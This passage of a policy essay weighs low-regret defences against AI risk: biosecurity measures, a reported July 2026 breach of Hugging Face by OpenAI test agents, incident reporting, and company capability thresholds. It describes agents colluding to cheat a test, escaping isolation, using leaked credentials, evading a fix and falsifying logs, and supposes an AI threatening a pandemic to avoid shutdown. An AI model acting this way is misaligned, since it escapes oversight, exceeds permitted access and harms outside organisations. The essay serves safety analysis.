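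The plan aims to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it. If the number of infected people doubles every three days, it takes about nine doublings, or 27 days, to grow from 0.1% of the population to half. The system would therefore have to raise the alarm by the time one person in a thousand had caught the disease. If the number doubled every two days, an alarm at the same point would give only 18 days' warning.

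*The Four Pillars* estimates that a first programme would cost less than about $100 million a year. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, told 80,000 Hours that the Center for Global Development puts the chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 at about 50% over the next 25 years. If the risk is steady, that is about 2.7% a year. At that rate, the programme would pay for itself if it reduced the damage from such a pandemic by $3.7 billion on average. COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, so the programme would need to prevent only a fraction of 1% of a similar loss.

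The benefit in ordinary outbreaks may be small, because a disease like COVID-19 makes many people ill within days, and hospitals might notice it almost as soon as a sequencing laboratory did. Only the extra warning time counts as a benefit, and only if governments use it. The gains would be largest for a slow, silent disease, which is rarer. The technology was also still at the pilot stage when the plan appeared, so the benefit is a forecast.

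An attacker might use AI to disguise a pathogen. *The Four Pillars* argues that AI capable of this should also be able to spot the disguise, because checking a result is generally easier than producing it. This is plausible for the analysis, but defenders still have to pay to collect and sequence samples every week, including during long periods when they find nothing.

### Respirators for people who can't stay at home

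If a deadly disease is spreading, most people can shelter at home for a while, but some have to keep power stations, waterworks and hospitals running. Studies cited in *The Four Pillars* estimate that the United States has between 12 million and 45 million of these workers. The plan would give them elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters.

These masks typically have a protection factor of at least 100, so the wearer breathes in at most one in 100 particles. If an infected person wears one that also filters exhaled air, only one in 10,000 of their particles reaches another wearer (1/100 × 1/100). If the danger comes from soil or dust, as it could with "mirror bacteria", only the wearer's own mask protects them. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise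 them.

The plan is to stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million by the end of 2027. That is under $17 each, although the same document gives a price range of $20 to $80. The budget therefore depends on a price below that range, which may be realistic for such a large order. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make the respirators for less than $5 each.

The masks keep for more than ten years. The Center for Global Development's odds imply about a 24% chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 over ten years. The table shows how much each piece of equipment would have to be worth to its user in such a pandemic to justify buying it now. The figures exclude interest and the cost of storage and delivery.

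| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastomeric respirator, within the plan's budget | 100 or more | $17 | $69 |
| Elastomeric respirator, at $50 | 100 or more | $50 | $207 |
| Powered respirator, cheap model | about 10,000 | $600 | $2,500 |
| Powered respirator, expensive model | about 10,000 | $2,500 | $10,300 |

At the plan's prices, a nurse wearing disposable N95 masks would use $45 to $90 worth in six months. A $17 respirator lasts as long without a filter change, so the savings on masks alone could roughly cover its price. At $50, it would also have to prevent some illness to break even, which seems likely for a nurse but less so for someone who works alone in a pumping station.

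The size of the respirator stockpile matters for the same reason as the height of the sea wall. The first few million respirators would go to hospital staff, who would probably use them in any serious pandemic. Most of the rest are for a disease so deadly that nobody would work without one. Powered respirators for 30 million workers would cost between $18 billion and $75 billion, which would be very hard to justify if they only protected against ordinary diseases.

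The case for the larger stockpile has to rest on the risk of catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at about 1% to 3%. If he is right, spending tens of billions might be sensible, but it would no longer be a low-regret purchase because its justification would depend on his estimate.

Respirators protect people much less if they take them off even briefly. If a worker removes a mask with a protection factor of 100 for a tenth of their exposure time, they breathe in about 11% of the particles, and the protection factor falls to about 9. Snyder-Beattie thinks people would be more careful in a worse pandemic. He argues that COVID-19 killed a great many people but was not deadly enough to make everyone do whatever it took, whereas South Korea contained the more lethal SARS virus. He may be right, but this weakens the ordinary case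 for the stockpile, because if people wear masks properly only when infection means near-certain death, the masks will do less good in a pandemic like COVID-19.

Supply was also a problem when COVID-19 arrived, because the US national stockpile didn't hold enough N95 masks for essential workers. *I'm pretty worried*, an essay by someone who works on biosecurity, warns that supply chains are still fragile and mostly just-in-time, so a sudden rise in demand could leave people without supplies. This is a good reason for governments to buy masks in advance, because if they wait for an outbreak, they will be bidding against everyone else.

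### Cleaner indoor air

Public health measures have largely ended epidemics of water-borne disease in rich countries, but respiratory diseases still cause pandemics there. Supporters of cleaner indoor air hope for similar success against airborne disease, mainly by using filters, ultraviolet light and vapours that kill germs.

Everyday air cleaning in schools, offices and hospitals could prevent infections every winter. If filters for a classroom of 30 pupils cost $300 a year, including electricity, and each missed school day costs the family and the school $100, the filters would pay for themselves by preventing three missed days a year across the class. These figures are invented, but the threshold is low enough to make the measure a promising candidate. A trial would have to show that filters prevent that many absences in real classrooms, since the forecast could be as wrong as the one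 for home insulation in Michigan.

*The Four Pillars* suggests spending $5 million to $10 million a year on research into emergency air cleaning, to find out whether ordinary people could turn a building into a clean room within two weeks using household or stockpiled materials. The goal is to reduce the germs that get in by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. This research is cheap, but it would bring almost no benefit in a normal winter.

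One candidate is triethylene glycol, a chemical that the gas industry uses. American factories already make enough of it to treat the air in all the country's industrial buildings. It seems to kill germs and to be safe to breathe, but the plan calls for more studies of both.

Special buildings can provide very clean air. Hospitals run clean rooms for patients without working immune systems, and doctors kept one such child, David Vetter, alive for 12 years in a sterile enclosure. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens that can withstand biological and chemical threats, but these shelters would hold only about 0.2% of the world's population. Nobody has shown that the same protection is affordable in ordinary homes. Even if it were, people would need to go out for food and to keep the electricity on, so clean buildings are of limited use without respirators.

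### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this screening helps whether or not the danger comes from AI, but it helps only against attacks attempted by a person or a machine, not against natural outbreaks.

That makes it a low-regret measure at best. Its costs include staff time spent on false alarms. If a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, its staff must investigate about 1,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. Some legitimate research will also start late.

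Many large DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, but a determined buyer can look for one that doesn't, and a state may be able to make its own DNA. Relying on a list is another weakness because defenders can't name every threat in advance, as *The Four Pillars* says about vaccines. Screening probably works best against people with limited skill and few contacts, who may also be the people AI would help most to attempt something new.

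AI companies can also restrict what their models do. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company also said protein design and some other biological abilities weren't available for general use in its most capable model. Such a restriction can delay useful medicine along with weapons. Screening affects only people who order something suspicious, so it probably hinders researchers less, but it doesn't address the knowledge a user has already gained.

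### Does it matter who starts an outbreak?

An air filter traps a pathogen whether it came from an animal market, a laboratory accident, a terrorist or an AI, so people who disagree about AI can still agree to buy filters. This is the strongest reason to start with detection, respirators and clean air.

Snyder-Beattie thinks these defences might also deter a misaligned AI from attacking. Such a system can't catch a disease, so it might release one to weaken humanity, or threaten to do so to stop people from switching it off. If people could survive the outbreak, the threat would be less useful. Military strategists call this "deterrence by denial", and Bernardi and colleagues count it among their avoidance measures.

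But a misaligned AI that is blocked from one method of attack could switch to another. Suppose it has a 20% chance of seizing power by releasing a disease and a 15% chance by attacking electricity grids, and can attempt only one. Good biological defences reduce its chance of success with a disease to 5%. If disease were its only option, the risk would fall by 15 percentage points. Since it can attack the grids instead, the risk falls by only 5 points, from 20% to 15%.

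A capable opponent could also follow one outbreak with another, or attack the defences, for instance by disrupting the factories that make filters. Biosecurity is still worth funding, because most of the case for it doesn't depend on stopping such an opponent. But a government that counts the full 15 points as protection against misaligned AI will overestimate how safe it is.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

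The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful case for software security. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did instead. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, mostly to find ways to cheat in the test. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging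 Face. Some of those whose reasoning the investigators read had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes how agents broke into Hugging Face. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in a software store they used to install programs. Two days later, one found 14 leaked Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They went from running commands on a single machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

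Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The intrusion was deep but did little damage. In a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company says the only customer content the attackers reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

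### Would ordinary security have stopped it?

Ordinary precautions would probably have stopped or slowed the attack at several points, but no single one would have been enough.

| Stage | Weakness | Would ordinary precautions have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents contact one another | Shared software store and credentials | Only partly |
| Agents reach the internet | Previously unknown flaw in the store | Updates couldn't have fixed it, but tighter network limits might have contained it |
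| Agents log in to Hugging Face | Leaked user credentials | Yes, if users had cancelled them |
| Agents run their own commands there | Unsafe handling of uploaded data | Probably, if a review had found the flaws |
| Agents spread to other machines | Credentials that opened too much | Yes, or at least they would have spread more slowly |
| OpenAI lets the tests continue | Staff didn't act on early alerts | Yes |

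The agents quickly got round a single fix. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI stopped giving new tests the shared credential that agents had used to leave each other messages. By 8 July, the agents were passing messages through folder names instead.

The last stage of the table may have been the easiest to prevent. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that someone had taken over the software store with administrator rights, so it shut the store down and repaired it. Tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. A rule requiring staff to stop a test when agents leave their permitted area would have caused OpenAI some delay and might have prevented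 the attack.

Better test questions would have helped too. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible ones would make the test more accurate as well as safer, so it is a good example of a no-regret measure.

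Large numbers of agents also increase the security an organisation needs. Suppose three independent controls each stop 90% of attempts, so one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. A burglar who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of success. If a thousand agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A fourth, equally effective control would reduce it to about 10%. Real agents may do better because they can share what they learn, as they did here.

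OpenAI similarly concludes that basic precautions remain "as vital as ever" but that organisations need several that don't depend on one another. It also claims that its new monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI is the company responsible and made this claim in hindsight, and the outside investigators didn't check its report.

Basic security measures pass the no-regret test fairly easily. Anyone can use a leaked credential, and cancelling one costs very little. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that Claude models entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, using methods as basic as exploiting weak passwords. Delinea sells security products and has a reason to stress such failures, but an unskilled person could exploit a weak password just as easily. Full isolation doesn't pass the test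 as easily. OpenAI is now putting risky tests inside two separate layers of network protection and keeping staff on call at all hours. An AI company that tests dangerous models may need these measures, but a school almost certainly doesn't.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how another precaution, safety filters meant to hinder criminals, unexpectedly hindered the victim of an attack. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open model on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours, which would usually have taken days.

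Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. This is probably a low-regret measure for a large technology company, but a small charity would do better to share a model or to know in advance whom to call.

### Reporting incidents

The break-in also provides some evidence for incident reporting. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and it contacted Hugging Face. The companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

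Other companies also benefited. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, cites release notes in which the maker of the software store credits OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Every organisation that uses the product can now protect itself against anyone trying to exploit these flaws, including human thieves.

An outside review need not be a significant expense for a leading AI company. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The same expense would be a serious burden for a start-up, so a reporting rule could reasonably require a short account of most incidents and a full investigation of only the worst.

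Reporting fails when the company decides what outsiders may see. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the official scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, so the investigators could say little about how the behaviour began. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although the investigators say they lost nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they note. They were also aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

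The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further by examining whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its cause. An online commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* proposed a law requiring access for such investigations after severe incidents, on the model of the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

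A law would solve the problem of companies that refuse, but it could also discourage companies from investigating their own incidents. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main American computer-crime statute. If a frank report makes prosecution more likely, a company has a reason not to look too closely at its own records. Penalties for hiding an incident would therefore have to be heavier than those a company faces after reporting one.

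### Public capacity to test models

A government with its own AI testers can check companies' claims without waiting to be invited. Such a team would be useful even if AI never caused a catastrophe, because governments buy AI for ordinary work and need to know whether it works. This argument is sensible, but it would justify only a team large enough to test what the government buys.

Testing also takes more than hiring a few experts. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, each so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI may be counting different things, but a public tester would need independent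 copies of the logs to find out.

Safety tests can also be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face came out of one, and a public laboratory that ran the same test with weaker isolation could cause the kind of accident it was set up to prevent. The laboratory would then do more harm than good, even if nobody misused AI. A small team that inspects companies' tests and records is therefore a safer first step than a large laboratory that runs the most dangerous tests itself.

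### Does funding show the same neglect?

Adaptation receives about 27% of total climate finance, according to an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. An equivalent share for AI would be hard to calculate, because a hospital that replaces its passwords or a school that filters its air is unlikely to record the spending as protection against AI.

Biosecurity does seem neglected in a familiar way. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* reports that the 2026 US budget proposal would cut $361 million from BARDA, the federal agency that pays for medicines and vaccines against health emergencies. Three new biosecurity companies, one of which builds DNA-screening tools, had raised $49 million between them, less than a seventh of the proposed cut. The essay considers such companies worth having but questions who will pay them if government agencies don't.

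The price doesn't explain this well. *The Four Pillars* notes that 40 million respirators at $50 each would cost less than one B-2 bomber, and it puts the total budget for detection, respirators and clean air at under $1 billion. The barriers that hold back flood warnings probably also apply here. But a proposed cut to one agency in one country is weak evidence of a worldwide pattern, and Open Philanthropy has given hundreds of millions of dollars to biosecurity.

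Software security is less neglected because a company that protects its own data keeps much of the benefit. Gaps are more likely in shared software that many organizations use but no one in particular pays to check, and in hospitals and schools with small budgets.

The table lists the measures. "E" marks an entry based on recorded events, prices or measurements, and "A" marks one based on argument, including forecasts and supporters' estimates.

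| Measure | Cost | Benefit without an AI catastrophe | Benefit against misuse | Benefit against a misaligned AI | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection of outbreaks | Under about $100 million a year to start (A) | Earlier warning of epidemics (A) | Can find unlisted organisms (A) | The same, if the AI doesn't disrupt it (A) | Nobody acts on the alarm (A) |
| Stockpiled respirators | $20–80 each (E) | Protection for exposed workers, fewer disposable masks (A) | Keeps essential services running (A) | Makes disease a less useful weapon (A) | There are too few (E), or people take them off (A) |
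| Cleaner indoor air | $5–10 million a year for emergency research (A) | Fewer winter infections (A) | Safe places to live and work (A) | The same, while power lasts (A) | People have to go outside (A) |
| DNA screening | Staff time and delays (A) | None against natural disease (A) | Stops some purchases (A) | Small if the AI has other suppliers (A) | The sequence is unlisted or the supplier doesn't screen (A) |
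| Software security | Low for the basics, high for full isolation (A) | Closes openings that any thief could use (E) | Fewer easy ways in (A) | Would have slowed the Hugging Face attack (A) | Attackers find unknown flaws (E) |
| Incident reporting | About $400,000 of computing for one review (E) | Software makers learn of flaws (E) | Others can prepare for the same attack (A) | Helped to trace the July attack (E) | The company limits what outsiders see (E) |
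| Public testing of models | Modest for a small team (A) | Checks on AI that governments buy (A) | Shows which abilities need safeguards (A) | Early signs of bad behaviour (A) | Agents falsify records or escape the test (E) |

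## How can AI policy go beyond low-regret measures while the disputes last?

Low-regret measures are usually sized for ordinary dangers. A hospital buys as much computer security as the risk of theft and faulty software justifies, which may be far too little if the pessimists about AI are right. More demanding steps include withholding a finished model, halting the training of the next one, and guarding a model's weights against foreign governments. These steps are expensive, and most of the expense is wasted if the danger never comes.

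Climate planners tie expensive steps to triggers, as in the adaptation pathway for the Thames Estuary. A similar rule could suit people who disagree about AI. Suppose a halt in training would cost a country 100 units, and the rule requires a halt only if models reach a dangerous ability. A sceptic who thinks there is a 2% chance of models reaching it expects the rule to cost 2 units. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects it to cost 60, but thinks the halt would prevent a much larger loss. Both could support the rule today without settling who is right. A government that refuses any such rule limits itself to low-regret measures, as the Bush administration did on emissions.

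The bargain works only if both sides agree on how to recognise the dangerous ability, and if the halt then happens.

### Who reads the gauge?

AI companies already have rules of this kind. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both name capability thresholds, which are abilities dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. The table compares these thresholds with a sea-level trigger.

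| | Sea-level trigger on the Thames | OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold | Anthropic's thresholds since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Sea level and other indicators | Whether a model can, unaided, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | Abilities such as replacing world-leading weapons specialists |
| Who decides | The Environment Agency, a public body | OpenAI | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
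| What must follow | Work on the next defence | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient, during development and before release | Anthropic's own planned safeguards; it only recommends the stronger ones to the industry |

Two people reading the same tide gauge will agree on the sea level, but deciding whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold requires judgment based on many tests. The company making that judgment also bears the consequences.

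The thresholds also change. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set one at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had replaced this with a threshold that is crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. It is not crossed if AI's help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. Each revision may be an improvement, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

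### How early must the warning come?

A capability threshold marks the level at which safeguards should already be in place, so it corresponds to the sea level at which a sea wall fails. In both cases, the trigger for starting work has to come earlier, to allow for the lead time. If a sea wall fails at 30 centimetres of sea-level rise and takes ten years to replace, and the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the trigger belongs at 25 centimetres.

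AI capability may grow by doubling instead of by a fixed amount each year. The formula then becomes:

trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If a capability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes a year to build, the capability will double three times before the safeguard is ready. The trigger must therefore be set at one-eighth of the danger level. The table gives this fraction under other assumptions.

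| Capability doubles every | Safeguard takes 4 months | Safeguard takes 1 year | Safeguard takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 4 months | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 7 months | 67% | 30% | 9% |

A small error in the expected rate of change matters far more for AI policy than for coastal planning. If the sea rises twice as fast as expected, the trigger falls from 25 to 20 centimetres, while the trigger for a one-year AI safeguard falls by half if capability doubles every three months instead of four.

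An early trigger is also hard to defend politically. Most people can see the problem when the sea has risen 25 centimetres, five-sixths of the way to the danger level. But when a model has reached only one-eighth of the danger level, a sceptic can reasonably say that it isn't close to dangerous.

The gap between tests adds to the lead time. If a company tests its models every six months, a model could pass the trigger the day after a test and go undetected until the next one. The lead time is then effectively 18 months, and the trigger has to drop to about one twenty-third of the danger level. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

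Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer below its thresholds. That would give just over ten months' warning on a scale that doubles every four months. In 2024 the company replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how much its models would improve, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size for the buffer. The science is immature, but uncertainty about the right margin is usually a reason to choose a generous one.

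Companies can safely set a later trigger for a safeguard if they shorten its lead time. If preparation cuts the lead time from a year to four months, the trigger can move from one-eighth of the danger level to one-half. This preparation is like buying the land for a flood barrier before anyone knows whether the city will need it. Anthropic's plan to fund "moonshot" research on information security is an example of such preparation.

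It may already be too late to build some safeguards before they are needed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes the problem of protecting models from state-backed attackers. He reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the protection by then without a pause or severe limits on the models' use. Unlike a town, which can't hold back the sea while it builds a wall, an AI company can stop training, which is why so much of the argument over triggers concerns pauses.

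### Tests that run out

The formula depends on measuring a capability all the way up to the danger level, which testers often can't do. For example, METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In May 2026 these estimates reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

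OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the material might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. That is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but a planner can't use it to work out how many doublings remain before the next danger.

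Biology is harder still. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Laboratory trials, like the one with novices, go out of date too quickly to settle the question.

Anthropic could add safeguards on its own as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

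### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had pledged not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

It still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the second, all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic makes no firm commitment outside these cases, although a later revision adds that it "would strongly consider pausing".

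Anthropic's main reason is that a lone pause might not make anyone safer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar argument to TIME, as Futurism reports. Anthropic also points to slow government action and to safeguards that no company can build alone. It cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

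Karnofsky adds that a lone pause would probably look like a false alarm, because the evidence of danger wouldn't yet persuade most people. Early triggers would face this political difficulty even if Anthropic's competitors were no threat.

Another reason is that the company itself judges whether a threshold has been crossed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an appraisal from the research group GovAI, explain that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a crossing, because doing so could require a very costly safeguard or a pause. This incentive grows as the consequence gets harsher. The obvious remedy is for someone else to decide, and Anthropic recommends that outside bodies eventually judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. For now, it must seek a full outside review only when a risk report covers one of the most capable models and leaves out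 important information, though the trust that helps oversee the company can also request one.

Many critics regard the change to Anthropic's policy as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the industry, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader discussing the article online reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty before the change.

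Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it wouldn't honour. The pledge was also weaker than many people believed, because an escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund still expect the change to make the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more open. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

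The collective problem limits the comparison with London. London's barrier protects London whether or not Rotterdam builds one, whereas one company's pause does little about its competitors' models. But Anthropic changed the rule before reaching the levels where it would have been hardest to keep. A trigger gives the public little assurance if its owner can withdraw it as the difficult step approaches, even when the owner has good reasons.

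The policy worked better for safeguards that were practical for a single company. Karnofsky believes it led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, and a written standard gave them a common goal. He worked on the policy, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Anthropic did start using these safeguards in May 2025, before it had proof that the danger was high.

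### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's threshold led to burdensome action within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation, its first for any model. By then, experts had watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system.

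Acting on "cannot rule out" gave OpenAI 25 more days than waiting for confirmation would have. Anthropic had taken the same approach to biology. It is probably the best available response to an ambiguous test, but it will produce more false alarms.

The precautions took substantial computing power and slowed development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. If a monitor flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

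The threshold doesn't fully explain this, because the two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. As with flood warnings, a disaster may have prompted action that a written plan alone would not have.

OpenAI also had little warning. It first treated a model as "High", the level below Critical, in February, and about six months later it could no longer rule out Critical. A safeguard that took a year to build would have come too late even if work had begun in February. OpenAI had to slow development so that its safeguards could catch up.

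When OpenAI confirmed the designation, it planned to release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. More defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This approach falls between a full release and a halt, and leaves most of the model's ordinary uses available. But it lets one company choose which defenders get the best tools, which will trouble anyone whose main fear is the concentration of power.

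OpenAI judged for itself that these safeguards were sufficient. In its tests of attempts to trick its models, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, although OpenAI has other filters behind them. In a separate test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

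### Who acts when a safeguard fails?

The companies' rules mostly cover what each company does with its own models. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they include too little about what everyone else should do if prevention fails. Suppose a model copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control but can't improve itself any further. The developer, the cloud company hosting the copies, power grid operators and several government agencies would all have to respond. Mengesha warns that they might not have discussed beforehand how to do so.

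He thinks companies will invest too little in preparing a joint response, because everyone benefits while the companies that slow down or keep staff and equipment in reserve bear the costs. A company may also prefer vague rules, because a precise trigger would weaken its bargaining position with regulators and competitors. Someone also has to pay every year to keep the indicators up to date.

Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games, in which players pay into a common fund to avert a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much money the fund needed.

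For example, suppose ten players would each lose 20 in a catastrophe, and nine of them have already paid 10 each to prevent it. If everyone knows that a total of 100 will prevent it, the tenth player can pay 10 to avoid losing 20. But if the required total is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, the tenth payment cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 60% to 50%. That saves the player 2 on average, which is less than the payment of 10, so the player keeps the money. Anthropic's zone of ambiguity could similarly discourage companies that would cooperate if they knew where the danger began.

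### A registry of if-then plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

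For example, an AI company might file a plan saying that if an agent reaches the internet from a test that should be isolated, the company will stop the test within an hour and, within a day, warn the owner of any system the agent has entered. A cloud provider might reply that it could cut off the agent's computers, but only if the company called a particular number. In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face a week after the break-in ended. A plan like this might have shortened that delay if staff had followed it.

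Companies with better plans might receive lighter regulation, public computing time or government contracts. They might also post a bond, a sum of money they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

The registry could make conditional promises more useful. Anthropic will match its competitors' safety measures in some circumstances, but only if it has strong evidence of what those measures are. The registry could supply some of that evidence. It would also let sceptics and pessimists compare plans without first agreeing on how likely each scenario is.

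Mengesha acknowledges several problems. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or be influenced by the companies or by officials who want more power. Organisations might file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, making everyone feel safer than they are. Countries and companies that distrust one another will hide their weaknesses. He suggests restricting access to sensitive plans, which would help with this secrecy but make it harder for the public to spot empty promises.

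The bond would also give a company a reason to set its own trigger high or describe it vaguely, because the company would lose money whenever it failed to act on that trigger. An outside body would therefore have to set the trigger or decide when it had been met, but that body would face the same ambiguous tests as the companies.

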